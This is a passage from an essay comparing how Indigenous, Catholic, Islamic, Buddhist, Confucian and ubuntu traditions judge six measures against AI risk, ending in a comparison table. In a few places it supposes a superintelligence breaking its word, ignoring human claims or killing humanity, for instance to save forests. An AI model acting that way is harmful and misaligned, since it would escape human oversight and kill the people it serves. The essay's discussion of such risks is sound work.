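Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, object to the common aim of designing AI for human well-being because they think it puts people at the centre of a world humans share with many other beings. They want people to treat AI systems as relatives rather than tools or slaves. Three of the four authors argue from their own nations' thought, and each speaks only for themselves.

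Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista tells a story about taro, Hawaii's traditional staple food. Wākea, the sky father, and his daughter had a stillborn son, Hāloa. The first taro plant grew from his buried body. A younger brother with the same name tended the plant, and it has fed his descendants ever since. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, a food made from taro, is on the table. Arista suggests treating AI as Hawaiians treat the land that feeds them. Her standard is *pono*, a balance that benefits everyone in a relationship. She thinks AI fails this standard today because people imagine it as a slave that makes its developers richer and more powerful.

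Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, starts from *wahkohtowin*, a kinship that extends beyond the family. The Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, but the categories are flexible. Some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them, and a record player is animate but a radio is not. Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether Cree people would accept AI systems as kin. Goulet immediately began working out how to address them, for example as *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. He would conditionally accept one himself, and he pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. Pechawis's dinner guests, who came from several nations, mostly opposed the idea, some vehemently. One was wary because companies had already developed AI as an exploitative technology.

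Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, explains that in Lakota cosmology a powerful being called Tákuškaŋškaŋ gives breath and spirit, and people can't create spirits. In this cosmology, stones also have an inner life. Her grandfather speaks of them as ancestors who see what is happening in the world and want to help. Kite argues that because computers contain minerals, anyone who forms a relationship with an AI system also forms one with the stones in it and the mines they came from.

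### What relatives owe each other

Calling machines kin need not imply that they have experiences. Lewis and colleagues think conscious machines are still a long way off, and a Cree speaker who treats a record player as grammatically animate needn't think that it feels pain. Kite asks whether machines already contain spirits, but any such spirit would come from outside and not from a programmer, so a pocket calculator might be as likely to contain one as the most capable AI model. The Dalai Lama held a similar view but was content to wait and see, whereas Kite thinks people should already treat machines with respect.

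If everything is a relative, though, an engineer can't tell from kinship alone whom to protect when relatives' interests conflict. Part of the answer may be that relatives needn't all have equal claims, as Goulet's giraffe example suggests. Arista's story also helps, because in it taro is the elder brother of the Hawaiian people, and they eat it. Kinship of this sort allows people to use a relative, and presumably to switch off a machine for a good reason, but not to act as if the machine had no claim on anyone.

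Kinship also involves duties on both sides. Lakota people have a ceremony, the *huŋká*, for making two people relatives, and anyone who wants to take part should be ready to give away all their possessions. Vine Deloria Jr., a Dakota philosopher whom Lewis and colleagues quote, thought that respect for other forms of life involves both self-discipline and seeking covenants with other beings on terms both sides accept.

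People can practise self-discipline on their own, but a covenant requires a partner that keeps its word, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would. Human relatives who break their promises risk losing help and respect that they need, but a system more powerful than everyone else might need neither. Alignment researchers can therefore take kinship as a goal, but they still have to work out how to achieve it.

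Pechawis wrote in 2018 that he feared hyper-intelligences that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples. He wasn't worried about "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. An obedient system could do enormous harm by acting on those values, but that doesn't make a disobedient one any safer. A company racing to serve its own interests might well build both kinds.

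### Guidelines and a research programme

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group developed these ideas at two workshops in Hawaii in 2019. The 35 people who accepted invitations included members of Māori, Cree, Lakota, Crow and Coquille communities. In its seven guidelines, the group asks developers to design AI systems with particular communities and, when a system is for a community, to answer to that community first. Each community would decide whether an AI system has a place among its relatives. The community's protocols, its customary rules for relationships, would guide the "use, role and rights of AI entities".

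Another guideline extends ethical review to the whole life of the hardware, from extracting its materials to returning them to the earth. The notes from the first workshop describe AI safety as "Responsibility to put things back". Most AI safety researchers use the term quite differently, but someone who accepted this responsibility would be unlikely to build a machine that nobody could switch off.

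Some of the same people now work on Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme with 48 researchers in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. The programme received a grant of almost $23 million, according to The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawake. The New Zealand branch wants Indigenous people to lead the development and governance of AI as well as use it, according to *Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa*.

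*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) criticises how AI researchers define intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper objects that this treats intelligence as a property of an individual, when what counts as intelligent behaviour depends on a community and its relations with the natural world. It adds that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement about intelligence that also made claims about racial differences in IQ.

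This criticism might lead to better tests of whether a system is useful to a community, but it doesn't make the system less dangerous. A system that was extremely good at achieving its goals in many environments could kill everyone, whether or not "intelligence" was the right word for its ability.

Lewis and his co-authors want communities to be able to build different AI systems. They argue that refusing to engage with AI would give existing elites more power, and AbuTaleb and colleagues make a similar argument about Muslims.

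### After the end of a world

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, objects to treating catastrophe as only a future event. His *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019) describes how the United States forced some Potawatomi people to move about 1,000 miles south in the nineteenth century, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. They had to adapt quickly to a completely different climate and ecosystem.

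In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread about climate change, including species loss, economic collapse and forced relocation. Some think they already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Whyte is writing about the climate, but people could object to warnings about AI on the same grounds.

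Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, make a similar objection to writing on human extinction and global catastrophic risks. They ask, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" In their view, such writing tends to treat the end of Western dominance as the end of the world. Theriault and Mitchell (2020), in *Extinction*, ask who is making the earth uninhabitable, and for whom. According to *Apocalypse from below*, critics such as Mitchell and Chaudhury fear that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, though other political theorists have recently defended it.

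Under one of Bostrom's definitions, a risk is existential only if it is both global and terminal, so the annihilation of a single people does not count as an existential catastrophe. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes him classing such an annihilation as a "local terminal risk" and noting that this had happened to several Indian nations.

Some of Mitchell and Chaudhury's accusations are less convincing. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that refuges could protect humanity from extinction and that some of their occupants might be hunter-gatherers. In *Bizarre accusations*, he complains that Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a plan to enslave people, when the obvious reading is that he would hire them. He seems right, because nothing in the idea requires force. A critic could still ask whether those people would be rebuilding their own world or somebody else's.

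None of this shows that human extinction is impossible. A people can survive the end of its world only if some of its members survive. Topash Caldwell (2020), in *Beam Us Up Bgwethnene*, retells a traditional story in which a figure called Bgwëthnėnė lifts the Neshnabék, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, into the clouds when the world ends. After the earth has healed, they return and learn to live again. In the Buddhist discourse about decline, people similarly hide until the killing is over. Someone who takes the Neshnabé story literally could doubt that a machine would wipe out humanity, but history doesn't support that confidence. Colonisation wiped out some peoples, and the accounts that Indigenous peoples give of living through it come from those who survived.

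A people that has survived one catastrophe has no less reason than anyone else to prevent another. Human extinction would kill every Potawatomi, Lakota and Māori person and end the languages and institutions they have worked to restore. Past catastrophe might still be a reason to give extinction a lower priority. A community that is losing its land this year can reasonably deal with that first, especially if it had no part in creating the danger from AI.

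The objection is most persuasive as a reason to count more things as catastrophes. Suppose two plans would each cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, but one would put its mines and data centres on the land of three small nations and scatter their people. Someone who counted only existential catastrophes would rank the plans equally, while someone who also counted the destruction of a people would strongly prefer the plan that spared those nations. Human extinction would still be the worst outcome, since it would destroy every people.

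Whyte's history also supports the fear of superintelligence. He thinks his Anishinaabe ancestors were probably surprised when American settlers assumed that they owned Indigenous land and saw no need to form kinship ties. The settlers had enough power to ignore obligations that everyone else took for granted. Many AI researchers fear that a superintelligence would treat all of humanity the same way.

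### The seventh generation

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of six nations whose homelands lie around what is now New York State. People often attribute to them the principle that leaders should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation to come.

Popular quotations of the Haudenosaunee seventh-generation principle are more specific than its best-known written source. People passed on the confederacy's founding teaching, the Great Law of Peace, orally for centuries. In the best-known English text, which the archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916, the law requires leaders to keep coming generations in view, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", but gives no number of generations. The number seven in the same passage is the thickness, in spans, of the skin that a leader needs to withstand criticism.

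Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, stated the familiar version in a 1980 essay, describing concern for the seventh generation as one of the first mandates given to chiefs. Parker's text isn't the only version of the Great Law, and an oral teaching can be much older than its first appearance in print. But the written evidence for the duty to the unborn is older and firmer than the written evidence for the number seven.

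At 25 years per generation, the seventh generation will live about 175 years from now. Someone who follows the principle can therefore care about extinction without imagining trillions of people in space. If Ord's estimate of the risk is anywhere near right, badly aligned AI could easily prevent that generation from existing.

Like Behrens's argument about the land, the principle could be about what later generations should receive, not whether there should be any. But Parker's text refers to the unborn of the future nation, which assumes that the nation will continue. Leaders who let it end would have failed in their duty, even if nobody suffered. This is a further-loss view, though it values the continuation of a particular people rather than the largest possible number of lives.

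Seven generations is a moving horizon rather than a fixed cut-off, because each generation looks seven generations ahead. But people might not consider a danger ten generations away until they had lost the chance to prevent it.

Whyte describes a different way of consulting later generations. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and he suggests asking how both would judge a decision made today. His example is the Menominee, whose reservation is about a fiftieth the size of the region they once used. Since the nineteenth century, they have harvested the reservation's timber in a way that keeps the forest alive. The forest provides income and also a place for ceremonies, which a plan based only on future earnings might have sacrificed.

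Nobody can hear from the unborn, so people may attribute their own wishes to them. Whyte admits that this dialogue is speculative. It works better as a check on short-sighted decisions than as a way to settle disputes about how risky AI is.

### Who controls the recordings

Lists of AI safety measures seldom include community control over data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how it can work. In 2018 it asked the public to record themselves reading Māori sentences, because it wanted software that could transcribe its archive of native speakers. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to train a speech recogniser.

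Te Hiku kept control of the recordings and turned down companies that wanted them. It developed a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which the broadcaster looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from. Others need permission to use the data, and their use should benefit Māori. suhairk's *Indigenous frameworks for AI* quotes Keoni Mahelona, a leader of this work, calling data "the last frontier of colonisation".

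A licence on one collection of recordings doesn't stop a company from using others, so effective control would require a law. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained partly on Māori audio from the internet, and people at Te Hiku objected that the company had not asked Māori communities for permission. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group faced a related problem with Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises objects and names them in Hawaiian. The app's all-Indigenous team still depended on software built around other languages and on dictionaries with errors from the colonial period.

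Community control over data would do little to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone, because developers could train one without Māori recordings. It protects against a smaller loss, in which a people's language survives but outsiders decide how machines speak it and who profits. That could make it a seventh measure, though whether it would be robust depends on how the other traditions judge it.

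### Verdicts from several peoples

The ideas of several nations give reasons to object to a single secured project. Pechawis fears powerful AI in the service of governments, which the project would create. The wartime atomic bomb project, on which the US commission modelled its proposal, is also a discouraging precedent. It displaced the Wanapum people from their land at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium. Later, Navajo miners dug uranium for American weapons without proper warnings about the danger to their lungs. A Haudenosaunee leader might have to consider the project if it were the only way to ensure a seventh generation, but so far it is not the only way.

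Outside audits with liability get the strongest support. The Working Group wants developers to answer to the communities their systems are built for, and Pechawis complains about the lack of public accountability. Kite would extend audits to the mines, so an audit of only a model's behaviour would miss part of the harm.

Regard for the seventh generation supports a negotiated slowdown because it gives leaders a reason to make sacrifices now for people not yet born. A slowdown would also give communities today more time to decide what to accept. Whyte quotes the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who says that the speed and intensity of change are a big part of why her people have trouble adapting. But Washington and Beijing could easily write a treaty without consulting Indigenous nations, and the United States has broken many treaties with them. Approval would depend on the nations' consent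 and on whether the treaty allowed small projects such as Te Hiku's.

Support for alignment research depends on the values and interests it serves. Pechawis would see little benefit in a system that perfectly obeyed a company with harmful aims. Lewis and colleagues would also object to putting human well-being above everything else. A machine that valued forests as much as people and killed humanity to save the forests would still fail by their standard, because people are kin too, and they write that "We flourish only when all of our kin flourish."

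The people at Pechawis's dinner table would have voted differently from him on AI welfare protections. Lewis and colleagues reject treating machines as slaves, and the Working Group takes seriously the idea that AI systems might have rights. Neither position requires proof that a system can suffer. Goulet's proviso and the story of the taro suggest protections that leave people free to test a system and shut it down. Pechawis expects many Cree people to refuse to accept AI as kin, so support for the protections would be divided.

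The lethal-decision ban probably gets approval, but the ideas about kinship don't clearly explain why. Kite includes weapons among the things that may have an inner life in Lakota thought, so she couldn't object to an autonomous weapon simply because it is a lifeless object. Human control also did not prevent the massacre at Wounded Knee in 1890, when soldiers killed well over a hundred Lakota people, many of them women and children. The better argument for the ban is that a soldier can refuse an order, while an obedient machine would let a government carry out such a massacre without needing anyone's consent.

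## Who speaks for a tradition and what its followers believe

Archer Pechawis argued from Cree thought that people might accept machines as kin, but most of his dinner guests disagreed. The other traditions have the same problem on a larger scale. Popes, jurists, philosophers and artists wrote the texts behind the verdicts so far, and their traditions' followers may never have read those texts or may think they are wrong.

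### How each tradition settles a question

When Catholic texts conflict, the higher-ranking one usually prevails. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Love, 2026) ranks apostolic constitutions first and encyclicals second, with letters from a single country's bishops and the pope's casual remarks last. Catholics don't have to share the pope's personal preferences, such as which baseball team he supports. The Church doesn't present *Magnifica Humanitas* as infallible, but it expects Catholics to accept such teaching sincerely.

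Fatwas have no such ranking, so a Sunni who doubts one mufti's answer can ask another. Most Shi'i Muslims choose a senior jurist and follow his rulings, so a leading ayatollah's opinion has something like the force of an encyclical, but only for his followers.

Buddhist institutions mostly govern monks. Thailand's Supreme Sangha Council can discipline a Thai monk, but it has no authority over monks in Tibet or Japan, and no lay Buddhist has to share the Dalai Lama's view of computers. The Chinese state once enforced an official interpretation of Confucianism. For most of the period from 1313 to 1905, candidates for its civil service examinations had to read the classics through the commentaries of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century philosopher. The state abolished the examinations in 1905, and today Zhao Tingyang and Chenyang Li can reach opposite conclusions about superintelligence and nobody has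 the authority to overrule either of them.

No council decides what ubuntu means, though a village council may decide what its members should do. Indigenous peoples, by contrast, have many authorities. The Haudenosaunee Grand Council can speak for the Haudenosaunee and a Māori tribal authority for its tribe, but neither could sign a treaty for Indigenous people in general.

Even a clear ruling may not change what people believe. Paul VI condemned contraception in a 1968 encyclical, and most American Catholics have never accepted that ruling.

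### One church, two verdicts on the bomb

The choice of spokesman can reverse the verdict attributed to a tradition, as it does with nuclear deterrence. In a 1983 pastoral letter, the US Catholic bishops accepted deterrence on strict conditions, as long as it was a step towards disarmament. According to Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the UN, Pope Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* holds that even possessing nuclear weapons is immoral, and Pope Leo agrees. A researcher would therefore record conditional Catholic approval from the bishops but an objection from the last two popes. Love adds that the Russian Orthodox Church blesses the weapons, so a researcher who asked about Christianity in general could also record approval.

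Her ranking decides between the bishops and the popes, but rank only partly explains why they differ. In 1982 John Paul II told the UN that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, so the bishops were following the pope of their day. A verdict should therefore be identified by its date as well as its author.

Catholic judgment of the single secured project could reverse in the same way. The project's supporters defend it much as the bishops defended deterrence, as a dangerous power that a careful state holds until something better is possible. A Catholic who reasons from the 1983 letter might approve of the project if it led to international control, while one who reasons from the recent encyclicals should object.

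People who compile religious opinion can also change the result by leaving someone out. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a draft for the G20 Interfaith Forum, surveys ten religious groupings but has no Confucian, Ubuntu or Indigenous section. Richardson says openly that where a tradition has made no formal statement, individual members speak instead. For Islam these are Yaqub Chaudhary, who wants people to be free to refuse AI, and the journalist Mayssoun Olabi, who sees AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that people resisted at first. Including only one of them would have given a rather different Muslim position. The Shinto section names only one person, the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang, and appeals to dependent origination, a Buddhist doctrine.

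The draft recommends that governments never grant AI systems legal personhood. But the International Islamic Fiqh Academy has left that question open, and the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group wants each community to decide what rights AI systems have. The recommendation would have been harder to agree on if those two bodies had taken part.

### What surveys show about believers

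*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence on belief in machine consciousness. It reports a May 2024 survey of a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The survey defined subjective experience as having a perspective of one's own, from which one perceives and feels things. The median American gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it and a 60% chance that one would by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1% and 70%.

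Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change the answers. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public when AI would probably have subjective experience, which they defined there in one line, 24% answered "never". When they asked about positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain, 47% did. A pollster could therefore make believers look more or less open to machine consciousness by choosing between these questions.

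Among the public, people who were more religious were more likely to support regulating conscious AI systems now, and to support banning them. Among the AI researchers, those who were more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems. Dreksler and colleagues controlled for age, gender, political orientation and use of generative AI, so the public's results are unlikely to merely reflect conservatism, especially since right-wing Americans were less supportive of immediate regulation.

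Their model did not include education or country, though. Leading AI conferences attract people from all over the world, and if religious researchers more often come from countries that are enthusiastic about AI, their religion may have nothing to do with their answers. The results could also be luck, because five predictors and fourteen statements give 70 associations in each group. Without a correction for so many tests, three or four of them would look significant by chance.

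Many Americans, religious or not, support slowing AI development. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which presents the Sentience Institute's nationally representative AIMS survey, reports widespread support for slowing and regulating advanced AI, and growing support between 2021 and 2023 for banning technology related to machine sentience. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a poll with its statement on superintelligence. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. About 70% of Americans identify with a religion, so even if every non-religious American agreed, roughly half of the religious ones must have agreed too.

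Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that only 5% support the present unregulated development. His conclusion doesn't follow from that result, because someone can want AI regulated and still want their own country to build superintelligence first.

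Researchers know much less about whether believers expect AI to cause human extinction. Dreksler and colleagues asked a related question, whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 59% of the public agreed that they would. A direct question about extinction could mislead, because believers who think prophecy rules it out would seem unworried even if they feared that AI would kill billions. Pollsters should therefore ask about mass death separately.

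Many Christians are comfortable using AI. Barna, a Christian polling firm, found that practising Christians in the United States use it more than most Americans do, and that one in three want their pastor's guidance on it. Christianity Daily reports that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, based on surveys that included 1,514 American adults in November 2025. These findings are in tension with warnings from the clergy, but Christians who use AI can still support strict laws on it.

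*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a study by Karatas and Cutright in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI. It also cites research suggesting that exposure to automation may weaken religion. If both are right, a correlation between faith and attitudes to AI would not by itself show which influenced the other.

### Religion or country?

Comparisons between religions are weaker still, because religion and country overlap heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Americans and 30% of Thais support a slowdown, and that religion makes no difference in either country. If the Christians in a survey are 90% American and 10% Thai, and the Buddhists are 10% American and 90% Thai, then 57% of the Christians and 33% of the Buddhists will support a slowdown. Readers could mistake this 24-point gap for an effect of religion, when it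 is due entirely to country.

People in Indonesia, Thailand and China tend to be much more positive about AI than people in the United States. Most Indonesians are Muslims and most Thais are Buddhists, so economic conditions probably explain their shared optimism better than scripture does.

*My Boss the Computer* (2021), an analysis of students' attitudes to AI managers, shows how small the measured differences can be. Its estimate for Muslim students is −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, there is about an 87% chance that being Muslim goes with a more negative attitude. The estimate for Christians is the same, although the paper describes Muslims as the most negative. Devout Muslim and Buddhist students seemed more anxious than less devout ones, and devout Christians slightly less anxious. The paper suggests that the Muslim result is due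 to the media portraying Muslims badly. If that is right, these students fear discrimination by a machine, and their answers are weak evidence about Islamic teaching.

### From Rome to Hiroshima

Religious leaders have also signed joint declarations. The best known is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister signed in February 2020. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023.

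Sixteen more signatories joined them in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) refers to eleven world religions, while Arab News Japan more modestly counts eleven religious institutions and two universities. The Vatican points out that 85% of people identify with a religion and that leaders of all the major ones have signed, and concludes that the Rome Call is "representative of most people on the planet". That would follow only if those leaders could commit their followers, and most can't. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists Confucianism among the faiths that signed. Some Confucian organisations exist, for example in Indonesia, where Confucianism is an official religion, but their signatures would not commit Zhao or Li.

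Fortune (2020) predicted that critics might find the Rome Call vague, impractical and unenforceable. We can check this by asking what a signatory would have to do to break it. On the Rome Call website, signatories commit to comply with its principles, one of which is that AI systems must be "understandable to all". Nobody fully understands how a large language model arrives at its answers, so on a literal reading Microsoft breaks the Call whenever it sells one. The principle must mean something weaker, and the longer text requires only that systems be explainable "in principle". The signatories also want AI that does not have profit or the replacement of workers as its "sole goal", which almost any company could satisfy because almost all companies have more than one goal.

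The Rome Call therefore provides little evidence about the six measures. Its principle that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does supports liability, but it doesn't endorse or reject a slowdown or a single secured project. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), a companion text from the same meeting, is more specific. It condemns attacks without human judgment and warns that states might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. But it asks governments only to take the necessary steps, so even a government that opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons could sign it.

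Andrea Ciucci, a Vatican priest who helped organise the Hiroshima meeting, told Religion News Service that if religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", whereas they can all work for the good of humanity (*In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, 2024). Agreement on general principles can also lead to firmer commitments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, but two binding treaties followed in 1966. These are fair reasons to sign a vague text, but signing one doesn't amount to a judgment on measures it never mentions.

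### The superintelligence statement

Paolo Benanti, the priest who advised Francis on AI and spoke at Hiroshima, signed a much more precise text fifteen months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. "Strong" and "broad" leave room for argument, but a company that built a superintelligence next year would plainly be doing what the signatories oppose. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within the month and has since passed 71,000.

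Other religious signatories include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical adviser to President Trump. Richardson also mentions Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders, but no Muslims or Buddhists. Benanti signed on his own behalf, not the Church's.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treated the evangelical signatories as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. But a few leaders are weak evidence of what millions of churchgoers believe, and the same leaders keep reappearing. The day after the statement came out, Kim and Moore signed a joint declaration on AI ethics in Rome, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Moore had also helped lead a group of evangelicals who wrote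 to Trump that May in favour of useful AI tools and against uncontrollable machines, so a tally across the three documents would count him three times.

It also matters who invites the signatories. The head of the Future of Life Institute's religion programme is one of the lead writers of Richardson's draft. The institute also supports a project to help pastors and imams deal with the risks of AI (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, 2025). This doesn't make the signatures insincere, but an organisation that already wants a prohibition will naturally approach leaders who might agree, so the signatures can't show how common their opinion is.

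### When companies ask the clergy

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups took part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helps run the initiative, hopes it will eventually produce norms that companies follow. She argues that regulation can't keep up with AI and that religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's moral safety.

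Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, calls such efforts a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that they start from the assumption that companies will build these systems and address only how to make them good. Baker's objection seems right about what the meetings can show. A rabbi who advises a company on how its chatbot should behave is contributing to something like alignment research, but we can't infer from her attendance whether she would rather the company slowed down.

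The Vatican has been closer to one company, Anthropic, than many Catholics like. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah sat on the panel that presented Leo's encyclical in May 2026. Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who chairs Meta's Oversight Board, said this made him nervous because AI companies would love an "ethical imprimatur" from religion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) quotes him and also Ciucci, who answered that the Church has to talk to the people who create the technology because they bear responsibility for it.

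The encyclical is some evidence for Ciucci's view. Like Anthropic, Leo describes AI as something developers grow rather than write line by line, but he also attacks the concentration of power in technology companies. According to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026), Olah asked the Church to remain an informed critic. Carozza's worry would be more serious if the Vatican began to exempt its partners from demands it makes of everyone else.

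### Scholars who write in English

Many of the arguments behind the verdicts on the six measures come from academics who write in English. Chaudhary, for example, has been a visiting scholar at Cambridge, and much of the philosophy of ubuntu comes from university departments, although the tradition is largely oral. A Thai abbot preaching about AI in Thai or a Nigerian imam answering questions about it in Hausa may influence more believers than any of these scholars.

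The scholars can answer that they are explaining what follows from a tradition, which nobody settles by polling its followers. However Riedener words his argument, it depends on what Aquinas wrote and on whether the reasoning is valid. Most believers have no opinion about embedded evaluators, so someone has to work out for them what their tradition implies.

This answer works much better for traditions with old texts than for oral ones. A reader can check Riedener against Aquinas, but Metz's principle of identity and solidarity has no founding book to check it against. Much of the evidence is what people in African communities say and do, so a philosopher needs to take them into account.

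The scholars also cannot predict what believers will support. A moral argument for a slowdown may be sound even if few people have heard of it, but a treaty needs governments to ratify it and voters to tolerate its drawbacks. If Indonesia were deciding whether to join, a good national poll or a statement from Nahdlatul Ulama, the country's largest Muslim organisation, would be a better guide to public support than even a very careful reading of al-Ghazali.

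## Where the six traditions agree and differ on the six measures

In this table, "Conditional" means approval on conditions. An S means that someone speaking from within the tradition has stated the main part of the verdict, and an I means that the verdict is inferred from more general teaching.

| Measure | Catholic | Islamic | Buddhist | Confucian | Ubuntu | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
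| Alignment research | Conditional (S) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (S) | Conditional (S) | Conditional (I) |
| Negotiated slowdown | Approves (S) | Conditional (I) | Approves (I) | Approves (S) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (I) |
| Lethal-decision ban | Approves (S) | Approves (I) | Approves (I) | Approves (I) | Conditional (I) | Approves (I) |
| Outside audits with liability | Approves (S) | Approves (S) | Approves (I) | Approves (I) | Approves (S) | Approves (S) |
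| AI welfare protections | Objects (I) | Silent (I) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (S) | Conditional (S) | Divided (S) |
| Single secured project | Objects (I) | Objects (I) | Conditional (I) | Objects (I) | Objects (I) | Objects (I) |

Only 13 of the 36 verdicts are marked S, and some of those depend on one or two people. For example, the Confucian approval of a slowdown comes mostly from Zhao Tingyang, and Chenyang Li would want the slowdown to end once machines were ethical. All the Buddhist verdicts and all the verdicts on the single secured project are inferences. The Indigenous column is the roughest summary because it combines writers from several nations.

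### The measures one by one

The lethal-decision ban and outside audits draw the widest support across the six traditions, while alignment research and the slowdown draw conditional support. One of the remaining two measures divides the traditions, but the single secured project does not.

Outside audits with liability are the only measure that all six traditions approve without conditions. The Vatican's 2025 document alone would not justify so firm a Catholic verdict, but the encyclical, as quoted in the Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI*, demands "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight", which comes close to naming the measure. The traditions would audit different things. Suzanne Kite would inspect the mines that supply the hardware, and an auditor who followed Thaddeus Metz would ask whether patients still had a nurse who knew them. An audit that satisfied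 everyone would be slow and expensive, which strengthens David Sacks's complaint that start-ups can't afford compliance.

The lethal-decision ban does almost as well. Only ubuntu ethics attaches a condition, which is that the ban must bind powerful states as firmly as weak ones. The ban had the most prominent supporters in 2026. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee warned in August that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". In October Pope Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban, but in the same message he asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", which could mean something weaker than a ban. An officer who watches fifty drones and can call any of them off is overseeing them, even though the drones choose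 their targets. That arrangement wouldn't satisfy the Red Cross, which objects to letting machines make the decision at all.

Supporters of the ban also disagree about killing by human soldiers, though they can still sign the same treaty on machines. Leo's encyclical calls just war theory "outdated", according to The Straits Times, whereas Islamic law and the Confucian classics allow some wars.

All six traditions conditionally approve of alignment research, but their conditions conflict. Lewis, Arista and colleagues don't want human well-being at the centre, while Leo insists that nothing may surpass humanity. A Muslim jurist wants systems that protect religion, and a Buddhist would prefer systems that help people want less. Research on whether a model is honest, or whether people can switch it off, would be useful under all these conditions. The traditions would be much less likely to agree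 on a single set of values for every model.

The slowdown does somewhat better than expected, with three unconditional approvals. The Catholic approval needs careful interpretation because news reports differ on what Leo urged. The Straits Times reports that he urged governments to slow the development of AI, but Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups* reports that he wanted its adoption slowed. These are different policies, because hospitals and schools could adopt AI cautiously while labs continued to develop it quickly. However, Leo also wants AI companies to compete less fiercely, which would affect development directly. The journalist Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two Catholic specialists in AI think the industry's own calls for a slowdown are worth heeding.

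AI welfare protections divide the traditions as expected, and no other measure gets such a wide range of verdicts.

Five of the six traditions object to the single secured project, and the Buddhist tradition would accept it only if the project kept its lead without force. That condition is hard to meet, because the project exists partly to stop others from building the same thing. Nearly all the objections concern a few people holding power over everyone else.

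### What the disagreements come from

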